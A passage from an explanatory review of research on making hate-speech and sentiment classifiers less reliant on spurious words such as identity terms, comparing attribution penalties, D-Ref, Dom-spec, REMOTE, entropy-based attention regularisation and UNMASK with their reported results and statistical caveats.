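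Liu and Avci compared both networks with a rule that flags any comment containing a listed toxic word. The networks did worse than this rule when training data were scarcest, and did better only with more data. The penalty did transfer knowledge from the list to the network, but it helped most when data were scarcest, and in that case a developer would have done better to use the list directly.

### Kennedy and colleagues' experiment with BERT

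Kennedy and colleagues extended the method to a pretrained model and to harsher text. Their main corpus came from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and had 24,353 training posts (2,027 hateful) and 1,586 test posts (372 hateful). A post counted as hateful if it degraded people or called for violence. A second corpus came from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and had 7,896 training sentences (1,059 hateful) and 1,998 test sentences (246 hateful).

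The 25 identity words on the list were chosen from those with the largest weights in a simple linear classifier trained on word counts from the Gab posts. They include "muslim", "women" and "gay", but also "race" and "religion". The list for Stormfront keeps the ten words that were also strong predictors there. The candidate words therefore came from the data, but a person still decided which of them counted as identity words.

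They penalised either plain occlusion scores or SOC scores, which average the effect of removing a word over sampled contexts. For comparison, they tried word removal, which deletes the listed words from both the training and test texts.

To test for false alarms outside the corpus, they collected 12,500 New York Times texts that contained the 25 words in equal proportions, and 5,000 with the ten Stormfront words. They assumed that these texts were harmless, apart from quotations. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten runs. F1 and recall are for hateful posts, and each news column is for the classifier trained on that corpus.

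| Training | Gab F1 | Gab recall | News accuracy (Gab) | Stormfront F1 | News accuracy (Stormfront) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 66.8 ± 7.0 | 77.8 ± 4.8 | 55.4 ± 2.9 | 92.3 ± 4.1 |
| Word removal | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 60.1 ± 6.6 | 89.8 ± 3.8 | 54.6 ± 1.7 | 92.5 ± 3.4 |
| Occlusion, λ = 0.1 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 69.7 ± 3.6 | 89.4 ± 4.3 | 53.8 ± 1.3 | 95.4 ± 2.3 |
| SOC, λ = 0.1 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 69.0 ± 3.0 | 83.2 ± 5.0 | 55.6 ± 1.1 | 93.9 ± 3.6 |
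| SOC, λ = 1 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 69.4 ± 3.8 | 90.1 ± 2.6 | 55.0 ± 1.1 | 95.4 ± 2.0 |

The spread between runs helps show which gains are real. For two sets of ten runs with standard deviations a and b, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √((a² + b²)/10). With the weaker SOC penalty, Gab F1 rose by 1.6 points with a standard error of 1.1, which could easily be chance. News accuracy rose by 5.4 points with a standard error of 2.2, so some improvement is likely. With the stronger penalty, News accuracy rose by 12.3 points with a standard error of 1.7, which chance can't plausibly explain.

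The fairest comparison with word removal is at λ = 1, where both methods classify about 90% of the news texts correctly. On Gab, the penalty's F1 is 3.2 points higher than word removal's, with a standard error of about 1.3, and it finds 69% of the hateful posts instead of 60%. Word removal's lower recall is unsurprising, because deleting "muslim" from a post can make an attack on Muslims impossible to recognise. On Stormfront, word removal did little harm but brought no benefit, and the differences between methods are mostly small enough to be noise.

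Every news text counts as harmless, so a model that never flags anything would score 100% on news accuracy. A penalty could therefore raise news accuracy just by making BERT reluctant to flag texts in general. Judging from the average precision and recall, ordinary BERT flagged roughly 360 of the Gab test posts, and BERT with the stronger penalty flagged roughly 400. The penalised model flagged more Gab posts but fewer news texts, so it had not simply become more cautious.

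That supports the idea that the penalty reduced false alarms from the listed words. Kennedy and colleagues report in an appendix how well the models found hate speech in a different corpus. When they trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, F1 fell from 42.8 to 41.9 with the weaker SOC penalty and to 39.2 with the stronger one. Removing the words gave 39.1. When they trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, F1 rose from 53.8 to 55.8 and 56.8 respectively, but ordinary BERT's results had a standard deviation of 5.5. So the stronger penalty clearly hurt performance from Gab to Stormfront, while its gain in the other direction may be noise.

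Kennedy and colleagues also compared the most influential words before and after adding the penalty. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking by average SOC score, while "poisoned" and "infection" rose into the top 20. They take this as a sign that the model had learned from the context of identity terms. That seems right for words that dehumanise people, but "stayed", which rose 5,606 places, also reached the top 20, along with "ought" and "alive", and these look more like new shortcuts that replaced the old ones.

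### Repeating the experiment

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the comparison, largely with the original code. Their F1 scores on Gab were all lower than the original ones, but the weaker SOC penalty again raised both F1, from 60.1 to 64.2, and news accuracy, from 70.5 to 74.6. Each gain is smaller than the standard deviation of ordinary BERT's runs on that measure.

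They say they reproduced the Stormfront improvement on news texts, but their own figures show a slight fall, from 91.9 to 90.9. On a Twitter dataset that Kennedy and colleagues hadn't used, in-domain F1 rose from 51.6 to 66.4 with SOC and to 69.1 with occlusion. They don't explain these gains, which are large for penalising a short list of words and would need checking before anyone relied on them.

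Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), a group that included several of the original researchers, got a less favourable result. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, they applied an occlusion penalty with a strength of 0.03 to RoBERTa, using the same 25 words. Their split of the Gab data was different, with about 9% hateful posts in the test set instead of 23%. They also tried a crude form of word removal, setting the listed words' embeddings to zero before fine-tuning. The table gives their Gab results over six runs.

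| Training | F1 | False-positive gap, templates | News accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 49.6 ± 1.0 | 20.0 ± 5.7 | 72.1 ± 7.3 |
| Embeddings set to zero | 43.8 ± 0.7 | 12.0 ± 2.7 | 83.2 ± 5.2 |
| Penalty | 43.4 ± 1.8 | 4.2 ± 1.6 | 81.2 ± 11 |

The penalty again made the model treat the groups much more equally in the templates, but here it lowered F1 by six points, as much as zeroing the embeddings did. News accuracy was no better than with zeroing, and it varied so much between training runs that a single run would be a poor measure of it. The penalty doesn't always lower F1, which hardly changed with only half of the Gab training data (37.9 without the penalty, 38.1 with it). On Stormfront, the penalty lowered F1 from 53.7 to 51.5 and raised news accuracy from 73.1 to 83.7.

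Jin and colleagues mainly asked whether the effect survives further training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on Stormfront with the penalty, then on Gab without it. News accuracy was 75.3, compared with 66.7 when neither stage had a penalty, and the template gap was 12.2 instead of 14.0. Some of the effect therefore seems to persist, but much less than when the penalty stays on during training on Gab.

### Identity terms used as insults

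Liu and Avci raise one objection to their own method, which is that people use some identity terms as insults, and a classifier trained to ignore "gay" will ignore it even when it is used as an insult. The same objection applies to token replacement and word removal.

Their results suggest that this did little damage on Wikipedia. Among comments with identity terms, the share of toxic comments missed barely changed, although it rose from 5.7% to 6.4% when they added the penalty late. However, these figures cover every toxic comment that mentions a group. Most of those comments are probably toxic because of other words, so a classifier could miss every comment that uses "gay" as an insult without changing these figures much.

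Kennedy and colleagues answer that SOC still lets the model use context, but plain occlusion kept recall on Gab just as high. Neither study counted insulting uses separately, so the objection is mostly untested. A developer could also leave a word off the list if people often use it as an insult, but the model would then wrongly flag more harmless uses.

### Words missing from the list

Fixed lists also go out of date when a new conflict or news story makes another group a target, and a list written for one community may not suit another. Liu and Avci admit their method shares the drawbacks of blacklists, and Dixon and colleagues hoped later methods would not need hand-picked terms.

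Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tested the effect of an incomplete list. They fine-tuned BERT to detect misogyny in 4,000 English tweets, with a SOC penalty on Kennedy and colleagues' identity terms. Then they removed "woman" and "women", the only two of the list's 24 words that occurred in their evaluation data.

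They compared both versions with their own method, which needs no list. It adds a term that lowers the loss when each token's attention is spread widely over the text, on the theory that a model that uses more context relies less on single words. The table gives the AUC on template sentences, averaged over 12 words for women, and the F1 for misogynous tweets in the ordinary test set.

| Training | AUC, templates | F1, test tweets |
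|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| SOC penalty, full list | 78.1 | 60.5 |
| SOC penalty, two words missing | 68.6 | 43.7 |
| Wider attention, no list | 80.1 | 70.8 |

Attanasio and colleagues conclude that reliance on a list is a serious weakness. The drop from 78.1 to 68.6 shows that the benefit depended on the two words. But if the gap in the list had only left the shortcut in place, F1 should have stayed near ordinary BERT's 70.2 instead of falling to 43.7. Even the full list lowered F1 by almost ten points. Results with the penalty also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 37%, compared with 13% for the attention method. Unstable training probably explains part of the drop in F1, and a weaker penalty might have avoided it.

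Penalising the listed words did not help on their other two datasets either. For Italian tweets, they translated the list with Google Translate, and the template AUC fell from 47.3 to 45.5. Every method they could compare on that measure scored below 50, which is worse than guessing, so this result is weak evidence about translation. On a set of English tweets about many groups, the penalty lowered the AUC from 69.4 to 56.2, while the attention method raised it to 74.3.

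Developers can extend a list, but only once someone notices that a word is missing. Liu and Avci's late penalty suggests that they can then avoid training from scratch, since two extra passes closed the false-positive gap almost completely. However, the late version had a lower F1 than the original classifier.

### Shortcuts that aren't identity terms

Even a complete list of identity terms would leave out spurious words such as "football" and "commentator". Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, looked for such words in corpora collected from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront without the usual keyword searches. They ranked tokens by how strongly each predicted hate across the four platforms, and two annotators sorted the top 200.

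Many of the misleading tokens had nothing to do with identity, such as "people", "country", "bunch" and "kids". Some were specific to one platform, such as "RT", which marks a retweet. A BERT classifier labelled a retweet that just said "I'm mad at this" as hateful, and Ramponi and Tonelli attributed this to the "RT". The annotators' agreement on how to sort the tokens was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

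Ramponi and Tonelli also hid misleading identity terms from the classifier. On other platforms, this reduced false alarms on harmless posts about minorities but made the classifier worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. When Kennedy and colleagues trained their classifiers on Gab, they likewise got fewer false alarms on news texts but a lower F1 on Stormfront. A list of identity terms mainly helps a classifier treat groups more fairly, which is a different goal from detecting hate on a new platform.

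Dialect, like other aspects of style, is harder to capture in a list of words. Jin and colleagues penalised words typical of African American English, because classifiers often flag harmless tweets in that dialect. They tested on such tweets, counting them all as harmless. Accuracy fell from 78.8% to 76.6% for one training corpus, but rose from 73.6% to 76.7% for half of another.

The penalty can apply to any word, not just identity terms, so a developer who knows that "football" is misleading can add it to the list. The difficulty is knowing which words are misleading, so Bose and colleagues look for them in the classifier's mistakes on a small labelled sample of the target corpus.

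## Choosing the words during training

Bose and colleagues call their method D-Ref, short for Dynamic Model Refinement. It needs the labelled source corpus and a sample of about 1,000 labelled posts from the target corpus. It replaces the list of penalised words after every pass through the training data.

### How D-Ref selects words

The first pass is ordinary fine-tuning. At the end of each pass, D-Ref builds a new list:

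1. Compute the attribution score of every word in the source training posts and squash each score into the range from 0 to 1. For each word, average the scores over all its occurrences in posts that the model labelled hateful, then do the same for posts that it labelled harmless. Leave out rare words and very common ones such as "the", and keep the top 500 for each label.
2. Run the model on the target sample and note the highest-scoring words in each post. How many to note is a setting, between 10% and 40% of the post's length.
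3. Collect the words noted in false alarms (harmless posts that the model flagged). Drop any word also noted in a hateful post that the model flagged correctly. Keep the rest only if they are among the top 500 source words for "hateful".
4. Do the same for misses (hateful posts that the model passed). Drop words also noted in harmless posts that it passed correctly, and keep the rest only if they are among the top 500 source words for "harmless".
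5. During the next pass, penalise the squared attribution scores of all the words kept in steps 3 and 4, wherever they occur in the source posts.

The words from false alarms are (F − T) ∩ S, where F is the set of top words in false alarms, T is the set of top words in correctly flagged posts, and S is the set of top source words for "hateful".

Suppose a model trained on the Waseem corpus processes this invented target sample:

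| Target post | Correct label | Model's label | Highest-scoring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complaint about a football referee | Harmless | Hateful | football, referee |
| A call for equal pay for women | Harmless | Hateful | women, pay |
| A claim that women are stupid | Hateful | Hateful | women, stupid |
| A post comparing Chinese people to rats | Hateful | Harmless | chinese, rats |
| A parent's post about school | Harmless | Harmless | kids, school |

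Suppose also that the top source words for "hateful" include "football", "commentator", "women" and "stupid", and those for "harmless" include "chinese", "kids" and "school". The false alarms supply "football", "referee", "women" and "pay". "Women" is dropped because it also appears in the correctly flagged post, and of the remaining three, only "football" is a top source word for "hateful". The miss supplies "chinese" and "rats". Neither appears in the correctly passed post, but only "chinese" is a top source word for "harmless". The next pass therefore penalises "football" and "chinese".

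"Women" stays off the list because the model relied on it in one correct decision. This rule protects words that are sometimes necessary, but a single post is enough to protect a word, however many false alarms the word causes. Conversely, if the sample had contained no attack on women, "women" would have been on the list.

D-Ref also misses "commentator", because no target post in the sample contains it. This does no direct harm if the word is equally rare in the rest of the target corpus. D-Ref only has to find the shortcuts that matter for one target, which is easier than listing every spurious word in the source.

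### What ends up on the lists

Bose and colleagues published the lists for two corpus pairs, with Integrated Gradients as the score. When Waseem is the source and Dynamic is the target, many of the choices make sense. The words from false alarms include "feminist", "female", "her" and "barbie", which fits a corpus whose surviving hateful tweets mostly attack women. The words from misses include "lesbian", "africans" and "chinese", which was on five of the six lists. These words fit the reversed shortcut that losing the racist tweets had created.

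More of the choices are doubtful when HatEval is the source. "Genocide" was among the words taken from false alarms after the fourth and sixth passes. Penalising it might help with "Genocide is never ok", but a post that calls for genocide is hateful, and a model that ignored the word could miss it. The same lists contain "kill", "destroy", "savage" and many insults. Like "women", these words don't determine the label on their own, but they often matter in context.

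"Hitler" was among the words from misses after four of the six passes, so the model had treated it as evidence that a post was harmless. A target score of zero would correct this. But the name is probably evidence of hate in many posts, such as ones that praise Hitler, and a target of zero discourages the model from learning that.

Other entries look accidental. "Chris", "david", "gorgeous" and "hopefully" all came from hateful posts that the model missed, perhaps because the words happened to occur in a few of the 1,016 posts in the sample. They could also be real quirks of HatEval. Drawing a second target sample and checking which words reappeared would help to tell these explanations apart, but Bose and colleagues don't report such a test. "Bloody" was on both lists after the first pass, which is possible because D-Ref ranks words separately for posts labelled hateful and harmless.

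The lists also change quickly. Only 11 of the 34 entries from the first pass remained after the second. Some words may have dropped out because the penalty worked, but once a word leaves the list, nothing stops the model from relying on it again. "Hitler" dropped out after the second pass and returned after the third. "Genocide" was penalised only during the fifth pass, because the list from the sixth and last pass was never used.

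### Results on six corpus pairs

Bose and colleagues tested D-Ref with BERT-base on every ordered pair of HatEval, Waseem and Dynamic, using five random seeds per pair. The table gives average macro-F1 on the target corpus, and its second row shows how much the ordinary runs varied. The fixed list combines the identity terms of Liu and Avci with those of Kennedy and colleagues. The "SOC" rows use Kennedy and colleagues' method, either with all their terms or with only those that predict the label in the source corpus.

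| Method | HatEval → Dynamic | Dynamic → HatEval | HatEval → Waseem | Waseem → HatEval | Dynamic → Waseem | Waseem → Dynamic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.2 | 63.3 | 67.5 | 52.6 | 60.3 | 46.7 | 57.3 |
| Standard deviation of the ordinary runs | 1.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | – |
| SOC, all terms | 52.2 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 50.1 | 53.5 | 45.1 | 54.3 |
| SOC, predictive terms | 52.0 | 61.9 | 63.6 | 54.8 | 57.0 | 46.8 | 56.0 |
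| Fixed list, scaled attention | 54.6 | 65.1 | 69.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 47.2 | 58.8 |
| Fixed list, Integrated Gradients | 55.7 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 51.7 | 60.3 | 44.6 | 57.6 |
| Fixed list, DeepLIFT | 54.2 | 64.0 | 68.1 | 52.9 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 57.6 |
| D-Ref, scaled attention | 54.9 | 65.1 | 68.6 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 48.7 | 58.7 |
| D-Ref, Integrated Gradients | 56.4 | 65.5 | 69.2 | 53.8 | 60.6 | 47.7 | 58.9 |
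| D-Ref, DeepLIFT | 54.2 | 64.8 | 70.7 | 51.4 | 62.3 | 47.1 | 58.4 |

D-Ref raises the average by 1.1 to 1.6 points. The evidence for single corpus pairs is weak, because only four of the 18 D-Ref results beat ordinary fine-tuning by more than the standard deviation of the ordinary runs. The averages are steadier. If the runs are independent, the 1.6-point gain with Integrated Gradients has a standard error of about 0.7, so some improvement is likely, but its size is uncertain.

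Bose and colleagues mark 10 of the 18 results as significant, using a paired bootstrap. This kind of test usually resamples the test posts, so it may capture little of the variation between training runs. They mark 48.7 against 46.7 on Waseem → Dynamic as significant, for example, although repeated runs there varied by about four points.

The results on the target sample are another reason for caution. D-Ref takes its words from errors in that sample, so it should help there at least as much as on new target posts. But the average rose by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on the sample. This gain equalled the one on the test set with DeepLIFT and was smaller with the other two attribution scores.

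D-Ref beats a fixed list by 1.3 points with Integrated Gradients and 0.8 with DeepLIFT, but trails it by 0.1 with scaled attention. These gains are small for a method that uses labelled target posts to choose its words.

Kennedy and colleagues' SOC penalty does worse than ordinary fine-tuning, but other attribution scores with a similar list do slightly better, so identity terms alone can't explain the failure. Tuning may be part of the reason, because Bose and colleagues tuned the penalty strength for D-Ref and the fixed list on the target sample but don't say whether they did so for SOC.

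They also ran Liu and Avci's original method, which averaged 51.9. It uses a small convolutional network instead of BERT, and the comparison includes no such network trained without a penalty. The low score therefore reflects the network more than the effect of penalising a list.

### Simpler ways to use the same information

A plain frequency test does nearly as well as D-Ref and doesn't use the target labels. Bose and colleagues used a chi-squared test to find source words whose frequency differed from that in the target sample, then penalised those words' DeepLIFT scores. This averaged 58.0, against 58.4 for D-Ref with DeepLIFT. They argue that a word's frequency may differ between corpora without the word influencing the model. That seems right in principle, but a difference of 0.4 points is too small to show that it matters here.

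They also masked the words D-Ref selected, hiding them in the training posts instead of penalising them. The table compares the methods by average macro-F1, including one that penalises both D-Ref's words and the fixed list.

| What happens to the words | Scaled attention | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask D-Ref's words | 57.8 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| Penalise D-Ref's words | 58.7 | 58.9 | 58.4 |
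| Penalise D-Ref's words and the fixed list | 59.0 | 59.0 | 58.8 |

Masking gave between a third and just over half of the improvement. The penalty was consistently better, but by at most 0.9 points. This fits the idea that hidden words still carry useful information. Combining the lists gave the best averages, but only by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

None of these comparisons includes a BERT model fine-tuned on the labelled target posts. D-Ref uses the labels to find words, and all the methods use them to choose between trained models. But a developer with 1,000 labelled target posts would surely try training on them first. In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) took a larger BERT model trained on HatEval and fine-tuned it on just 394 labelled Gab posts, which raised its F1 on Gab from 31.4 to 40.7. Their corpus and measure differ from those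 in the D-Ref experiments, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but it's quite possible that direct training would beat D-Ref.

### Selecting words without target labels

Bose and colleagues removed most of the need for target labels in a second method, Dom-spec. It assumes that a word causes trouble if it is typical of the source corpus and also influences the model's labels:

1. Train a simple linear classifier on word counts to tell source posts from unlabelled target posts. Keep the 750 words that most strongly indicate the source.
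2. Continue BERT's pretraining on the unlabelled target posts, so that it practises predicting hidden words in the new kind of text.
3. Fine-tune it on the labelled source posts. After every pass, rank the source words by their average attribution score for each label, as in D-Ref, and take the top 250 for each.
4. Penalise the words that are in both groups during the next pass.

Dom-spec penalises words that indicate the source corpus and also have a high average score for "hateful". The words that indicate the source stay the same throughout training, while the high-scoring words change with the model. If "football" is common in Waseem and rare in HatEval, Dom-spec penalises it when its average score is high. "Women" is common in both corpora, so it should stay off the list of penalised words even if it causes many false alarms.

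The lists for Waseem → HatEval include "football", "sports", "commentary", "gaming" and "xbox", but also "museum", "furniture", "georgia" and many word fragments. A fragment such as "##il" can belong to unrelated words, so penalising it affects all of them. The lists for Dynamic → Waseem contain "koreans", "handicapped", "buddhist" and "catholics", which are probably rare in the Waseem corpus. Ignoring these words may not hurt performance on Waseem, but it would be a poor choice for a classifier meant to protect the groups they name elsewhere.

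Every model in the next table had the extra pretraining on target text, and every penalty used DeepLIFT. The D-Ref row comes from the earlier experiments, where the model without a penalty had the same scores.

| Method | HatEval → Dynamic | Dynamic → HatEval | HatEval → Waseem | Waseem → HatEval | Dynamic → Waseem | Waseem → Dynamic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 56.6 | 66.2 | 70.0 | 50.9 | 61.4 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
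| Fixed list | 58.5 | 66.5 | 70.3 | 51.2 | 70.3 | 42.7 | 59.9 |
| Dom-spec | 58.8 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 52.9 | 63.6 | 48.8 | 60.5 |
| D-Ref | 58.8 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 52.4 | 64.7 | 51.5 | 60.8 |

Dom-spec's gain of 2.4 points has a standard error of about 0.6 if the runs are independent, so it is much more certain than the D-Ref gains without extra pretraining. Dom-spec also improved results on all six pairs, though by only 0.2 points on one. With scaled attention, however, the average rose only to 59.2.

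The fixed list seems almost as good as Dom-spec only because of one pair, Dynamic → Waseem, where it raised macro-F1 from 61.4 to 70.3. Over the other five pairs, its average gain was 0.4 points, compared with 2.4 for Dom-spec. Bose and colleagues suggest that the list helped on Dynamic → Waseem because Dynamic contains many identity terms, so penalising them made the model rely on more general signs of hate. But the same list with scaled attention scored 60.0 on that pair, slightly worse than no penalty, so the explanation must involve something specific to DeepLIFT or to how the penalised models trained.

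D-Ref scores 0.3 points higher than Dom-spec with DeepLIFT and 0.4 points higher with scaled attention. Both differences are well within the noise, so using target labels to select the words may not help here. Both methods still use the labelled target sample to choose the penalty strength and decide when to stop training.

Dom-spec prefers to penalise words that are rare in the target corpus, so few of the target posts that the model gets wrong can contain them. This makes it unclear how the penalty helps. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that the words whose scores fall in the target posts that Dom-spec corrected may not be the words they penalised. They propose that the model learns to use the wider context once it can no longer rely on source-specific words. In their examples, attribution moves towards phrases that seem relevant, but they chose those examples from the corrected posts.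 The gains could also come from a general change in how the model trains.

### Comparisons with domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the broader task of preparing a model trained on one kind of data for another, often with unlabelled target text. Bose and colleagues compared Dom-spec with four existing methods on the same six pairs:

| Method | How it adapts | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PERL | Masks and predicts words that are common in both corpora and predict the source labels | 53.8 |
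| HATN | Uses attention and an adversarial network to find such shared words | 54.0 |
| AAD | Trains BERT until a second network can't tell source posts from target posts | 55.2 |
| Data augmentation | Inserts hateful target terms into posts from another dataset of negative text | 55.4 |

All four did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with no adaptation, which averaged 57.3 in the D-Ref experiments. The first three came from work on sentiment, where reviews of different products share many useful words. Bose and colleagues found that shared words worked less well for hate speech. The augmented posts were often incomprehensible. These methods are therefore weak baselines, and continued pretraining on target text is the better comparison.

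Continued pretraining raised the average by 0.8 points, but it lowered macro-F1 from 46.7 to 43.5 on Waseem → Dynamic. Part of the gain from D-Ref and Dom-spec on that pair makes up for this loss. AAD did best on that pair, with 53.0, but scored only 48.3 on Dynamic → Waseem, so a developer who tested only one pair could easily pick the wrong method.

### Human advice on attribution scores

Yao and colleagues let people correct a model while viewing its attribution scores. Their method, REMOTE, starts with a classifier trained on a source corpus that is no longer available. Annotators see unlabelled target posts with each word coloured by its SOC score. They label each post and, if the scores look wrong, describe the problem and say which scores should go up or down.

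In one example, a model missed a hateful post about Sweden. The annotator might advise a neutral score for "Sweden" and a higher one for "failure". In another example, a sentiment model rated "They prove more distressing than attractive" as positive, and the advice was to raise the score of "distressing" when it comes directly before "than" and a positive word.

A parser turns each piece of advice into a logical rule, and software applies the rule to other unlabelled target posts. Strict matching requires the words to fit the rule closely, while soft matching also accepts words with similar meanings, so the rule about "distressing" also covers "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining". Training then pushes the chosen scores towards 0 or 1, depending on the advice. Each matched post also receives the annotator's label, which Yao and colleagues call noisy because the rule may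 not fit the post.

REMOTE can also adjust how two words or phrases work together. The interaction score for phrases p and q is

φ(p) − φ₋q(p),

where φ₋q(p) is the score of p after q has been masked. If "women" scores 0.8 in "I hate women" and 0.1 with "hate" masked, the interaction is 0.7. This gives annotators a way to preserve context that a penalty on "women" alone might suppress.

In 80 minutes, annotators labelled 212 Gab posts and wrote 34 pieces of advice, which soft matching extended to 370 posts. Labelling took 12 seconds per post, inspecting the scores took 5 and writing advice took 25. Yao and colleagues compared REMOTE with fine-tuning on as many labelled target posts as people could produce in the same time. They used BERT-Large and report target F1 over three runs:

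| Training | HatEval → Gab | Stormfront → Gab | Music reviews → film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 31.4 | 41.9 | 87.7 |
| Fine-tuning on labels that cost the same time | 40.7 | 45.0 | 88.5 |
| Same labels, keeping outputs close to the source model's | 43.3 | 48.8 | 89.4 |
| Advice on scores only | 37.5 | 45.7 | 89.4 |
| Advice and noisy labels | 46.1 | 52.2 | 90.3 |
| Fine-tuning on all target labels | 52.5 | 53.8 | 94.4 |

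REMOTE did best for the time spent, although the differences on film reviews were small. The reported time may be too low, because it roughly matches the labelling, inspecting and writing alone, and two other annotators also checked each piece of advice.

Most of the gain came from the noisy labels. When Yao and colleagues repeated the HatEval test with BERT-base, fine-tuning on the noisy labels alone raised F1 from 29.5 to 45.1. Adding advice on the scores raised it to 47.2 with Integrated Gradients and 46.6 with SOC. Keeping the weights close to the source model's, without any advice, gave 46.3. For hate speech, the training data also included at least 1,400 randomly chosen Gab posts that Yao and colleagues assumed were harmless.

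Advice on scores did help without the noisy labels, raising F1 from 29.5 to 39.9. But advice written for harmless posts raised it only to 32.1, so nearly all the benefit came from hateful posts, where annotators could ask for higher scores on hateful words. REMOTE is therefore only partly a test of penalising spurious words. Marking "failure" as important gives the model new information about the task that a penalty on "Sweden" doesn't.

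### Spreading attention over the text

The attention method of Attanasio and colleagues, EAR (Entropy-based Attention Regularization), avoids choosing words altogether. At each layer of BERT, it averages a token's attention weights over the layer's parallel sets of weights, turns the averages into probabilities a with a softmax function, and computes their entropy:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ,

where aᵢⱼ is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. Entropy is highest when the shares are equal. EAR averages it over the tokens in each layer, adds up the layers, multiplies by a strength α and subtracts the result from the classification loss.

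The weights already add up to 1, and applying softmax to them makes them much more equal. In a text of 20 tokens, the entropy is 3.00 when attention is perfectly even and 2.95 when it all goes to one token. The measure therefore has a narrow range, and its effect depends heavily on α.

Wide attention also doesn't guarantee low reliance on a word. Even when a token collects information from the whole sentence, the word "women" can still determine the label. EAR has done less well in later comparisons than in Attanasio and colleagues' own tests. When Bose and colleagues added it to BERT with continued pretraining, average macro-F1 on other corpora fell from 58.1 to 57.3.

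Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested EAR on real online comments. One of their measures approximates how much a model relies on identity terms. They replaced the words for one group with those for another and recorded how much the probability of the predicted label changed. For BERT, EAR reduced the average change from 3.17 to 2.95 points for race, left it almost the same for gender (0.66 and 0.67), and increased it from 1.27 to 1.58 for religion. The gap between groups in missed toxic comments narrowed for gender and religion but widened for race. EAR may help in some cases, but it didn't consistently make BERT less dependent on identity terms.

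Attanasio and colleagues also use entropy to find suspicious words in an ordinary fine-tuned model. The words with the narrowest attention in their English misogyny corpus include "girls", "stupid", "shut" and "trying", along with several insults. They warn that such a list can omit harmful words and include harmless ones, and advise against building a new model from it alone. The same caution seems sensible for D-Ref, which uses its lists in the next pass without anyone checking them.

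### Penalising whatever scores highest

In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) choose the words to penalise from within each training text. They multiply RoBERTa's final representation of each token by the gradient of the classification loss and sum the results to get the token's score. They penalise the squared scores of the quarter of tokens whose scores are largest in absolute value. The method requires no word list and no text or labels from the target domain.

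This rule does not distinguish spurious words from useful ones. In "The hotel was excellent", the top-scoring word may well be "excellent", and the method would penalise it. The scores also come from the last layer, where each position already holds information from the surrounding words.

Harkare and colleagues trained on three of four kinds of text (film reviews, product reviews, hotel reviews and tweets) and tested on the fourth, with eight seeds. Tweets were by far the hardest. On tweets, the gap in F1 between source and target was 0.244 with the penalty, and 0.261 when random tokens replaced the top-scoring ones in the fuller version of the method. That difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. On the three kinds of reviews, choosing tokens by score was no better than choosing them at random.

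They present the method as competitive with four methods for training on several domains, and its F1 on tweets was 0.706, against 0.688 to 0.707 for the others. But their results don't include an ordinary RoBERTa trained on the same three sources combined. Their ordinary models were each trained on a single source, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty improved on plain fine-tuning with the same data.

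Some recent methods still need a list of spurious words, including the penalty proposed by Ghitu and colleagues (2025). Others look for shortcuts inside the network. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) used actors' names as shortcuts in film reviews and found attention heads that focused on these names. The heads pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the heads' effect back to particular words, then switched off the heads instead of penalising the words.

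### Patterns proposed by a language model

A large language model can suggest which patterns might be misleading, so that no person has to read the corpus. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave the model batches of training texts without their labels and asked for surface patterns that weren't logically necessary for the task. The model wrote each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, so a computer could check every text for it.

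UNMASK then tests the proposals in three stages:

1. Check whether the pattern predicts a label in one part of the training data, correct for the number of patterns tested, and repeat the check on another part.
2. Check whether the classifier gives that label too often to texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label.
3. Have OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rewrite texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and measure whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. A language model from another developer checks that the label really stays the same.

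The third stage directly measures how much a classifier relies on a word. For "genocide", it would compare the classifier's output for "Genocide is never ok" with its output for a version that keeps the meaning but avoids the word. D-Ref has no such test and uses attribution scores throughout.

For natural language inference, statistical checks left ten patterns, but in the test only nine affected BERT and six affected RoBERTa. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. A word list based only on counts would have included it because it was strongly linked to contradiction in the data, with an odds ratio of 10, but removing it had no clear effect on either model.

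Ravuru and Srivastava also compared ways of finding patterns in a large set of online comments. They used the patterns to divide the comments into groups, then retrained BERT's final layer on equal numbers from each group. The table gives worst-group accuracy over three runs, where each group combines one of eight identities with one of the two labels.

| How they found the patterns | Worst-group accuracy |
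|---|---|
| No patterns, ordinary training | 59.0 ± 1.3 |
| Word statistics | 64.8 ± 6.9 |
| Language model, unfiltered | 65.1 ± 4.2 |
| Word statistics, filtered | 68.2 ± 0.9 |
| UNMASK | 71.8 ± 1.9 |

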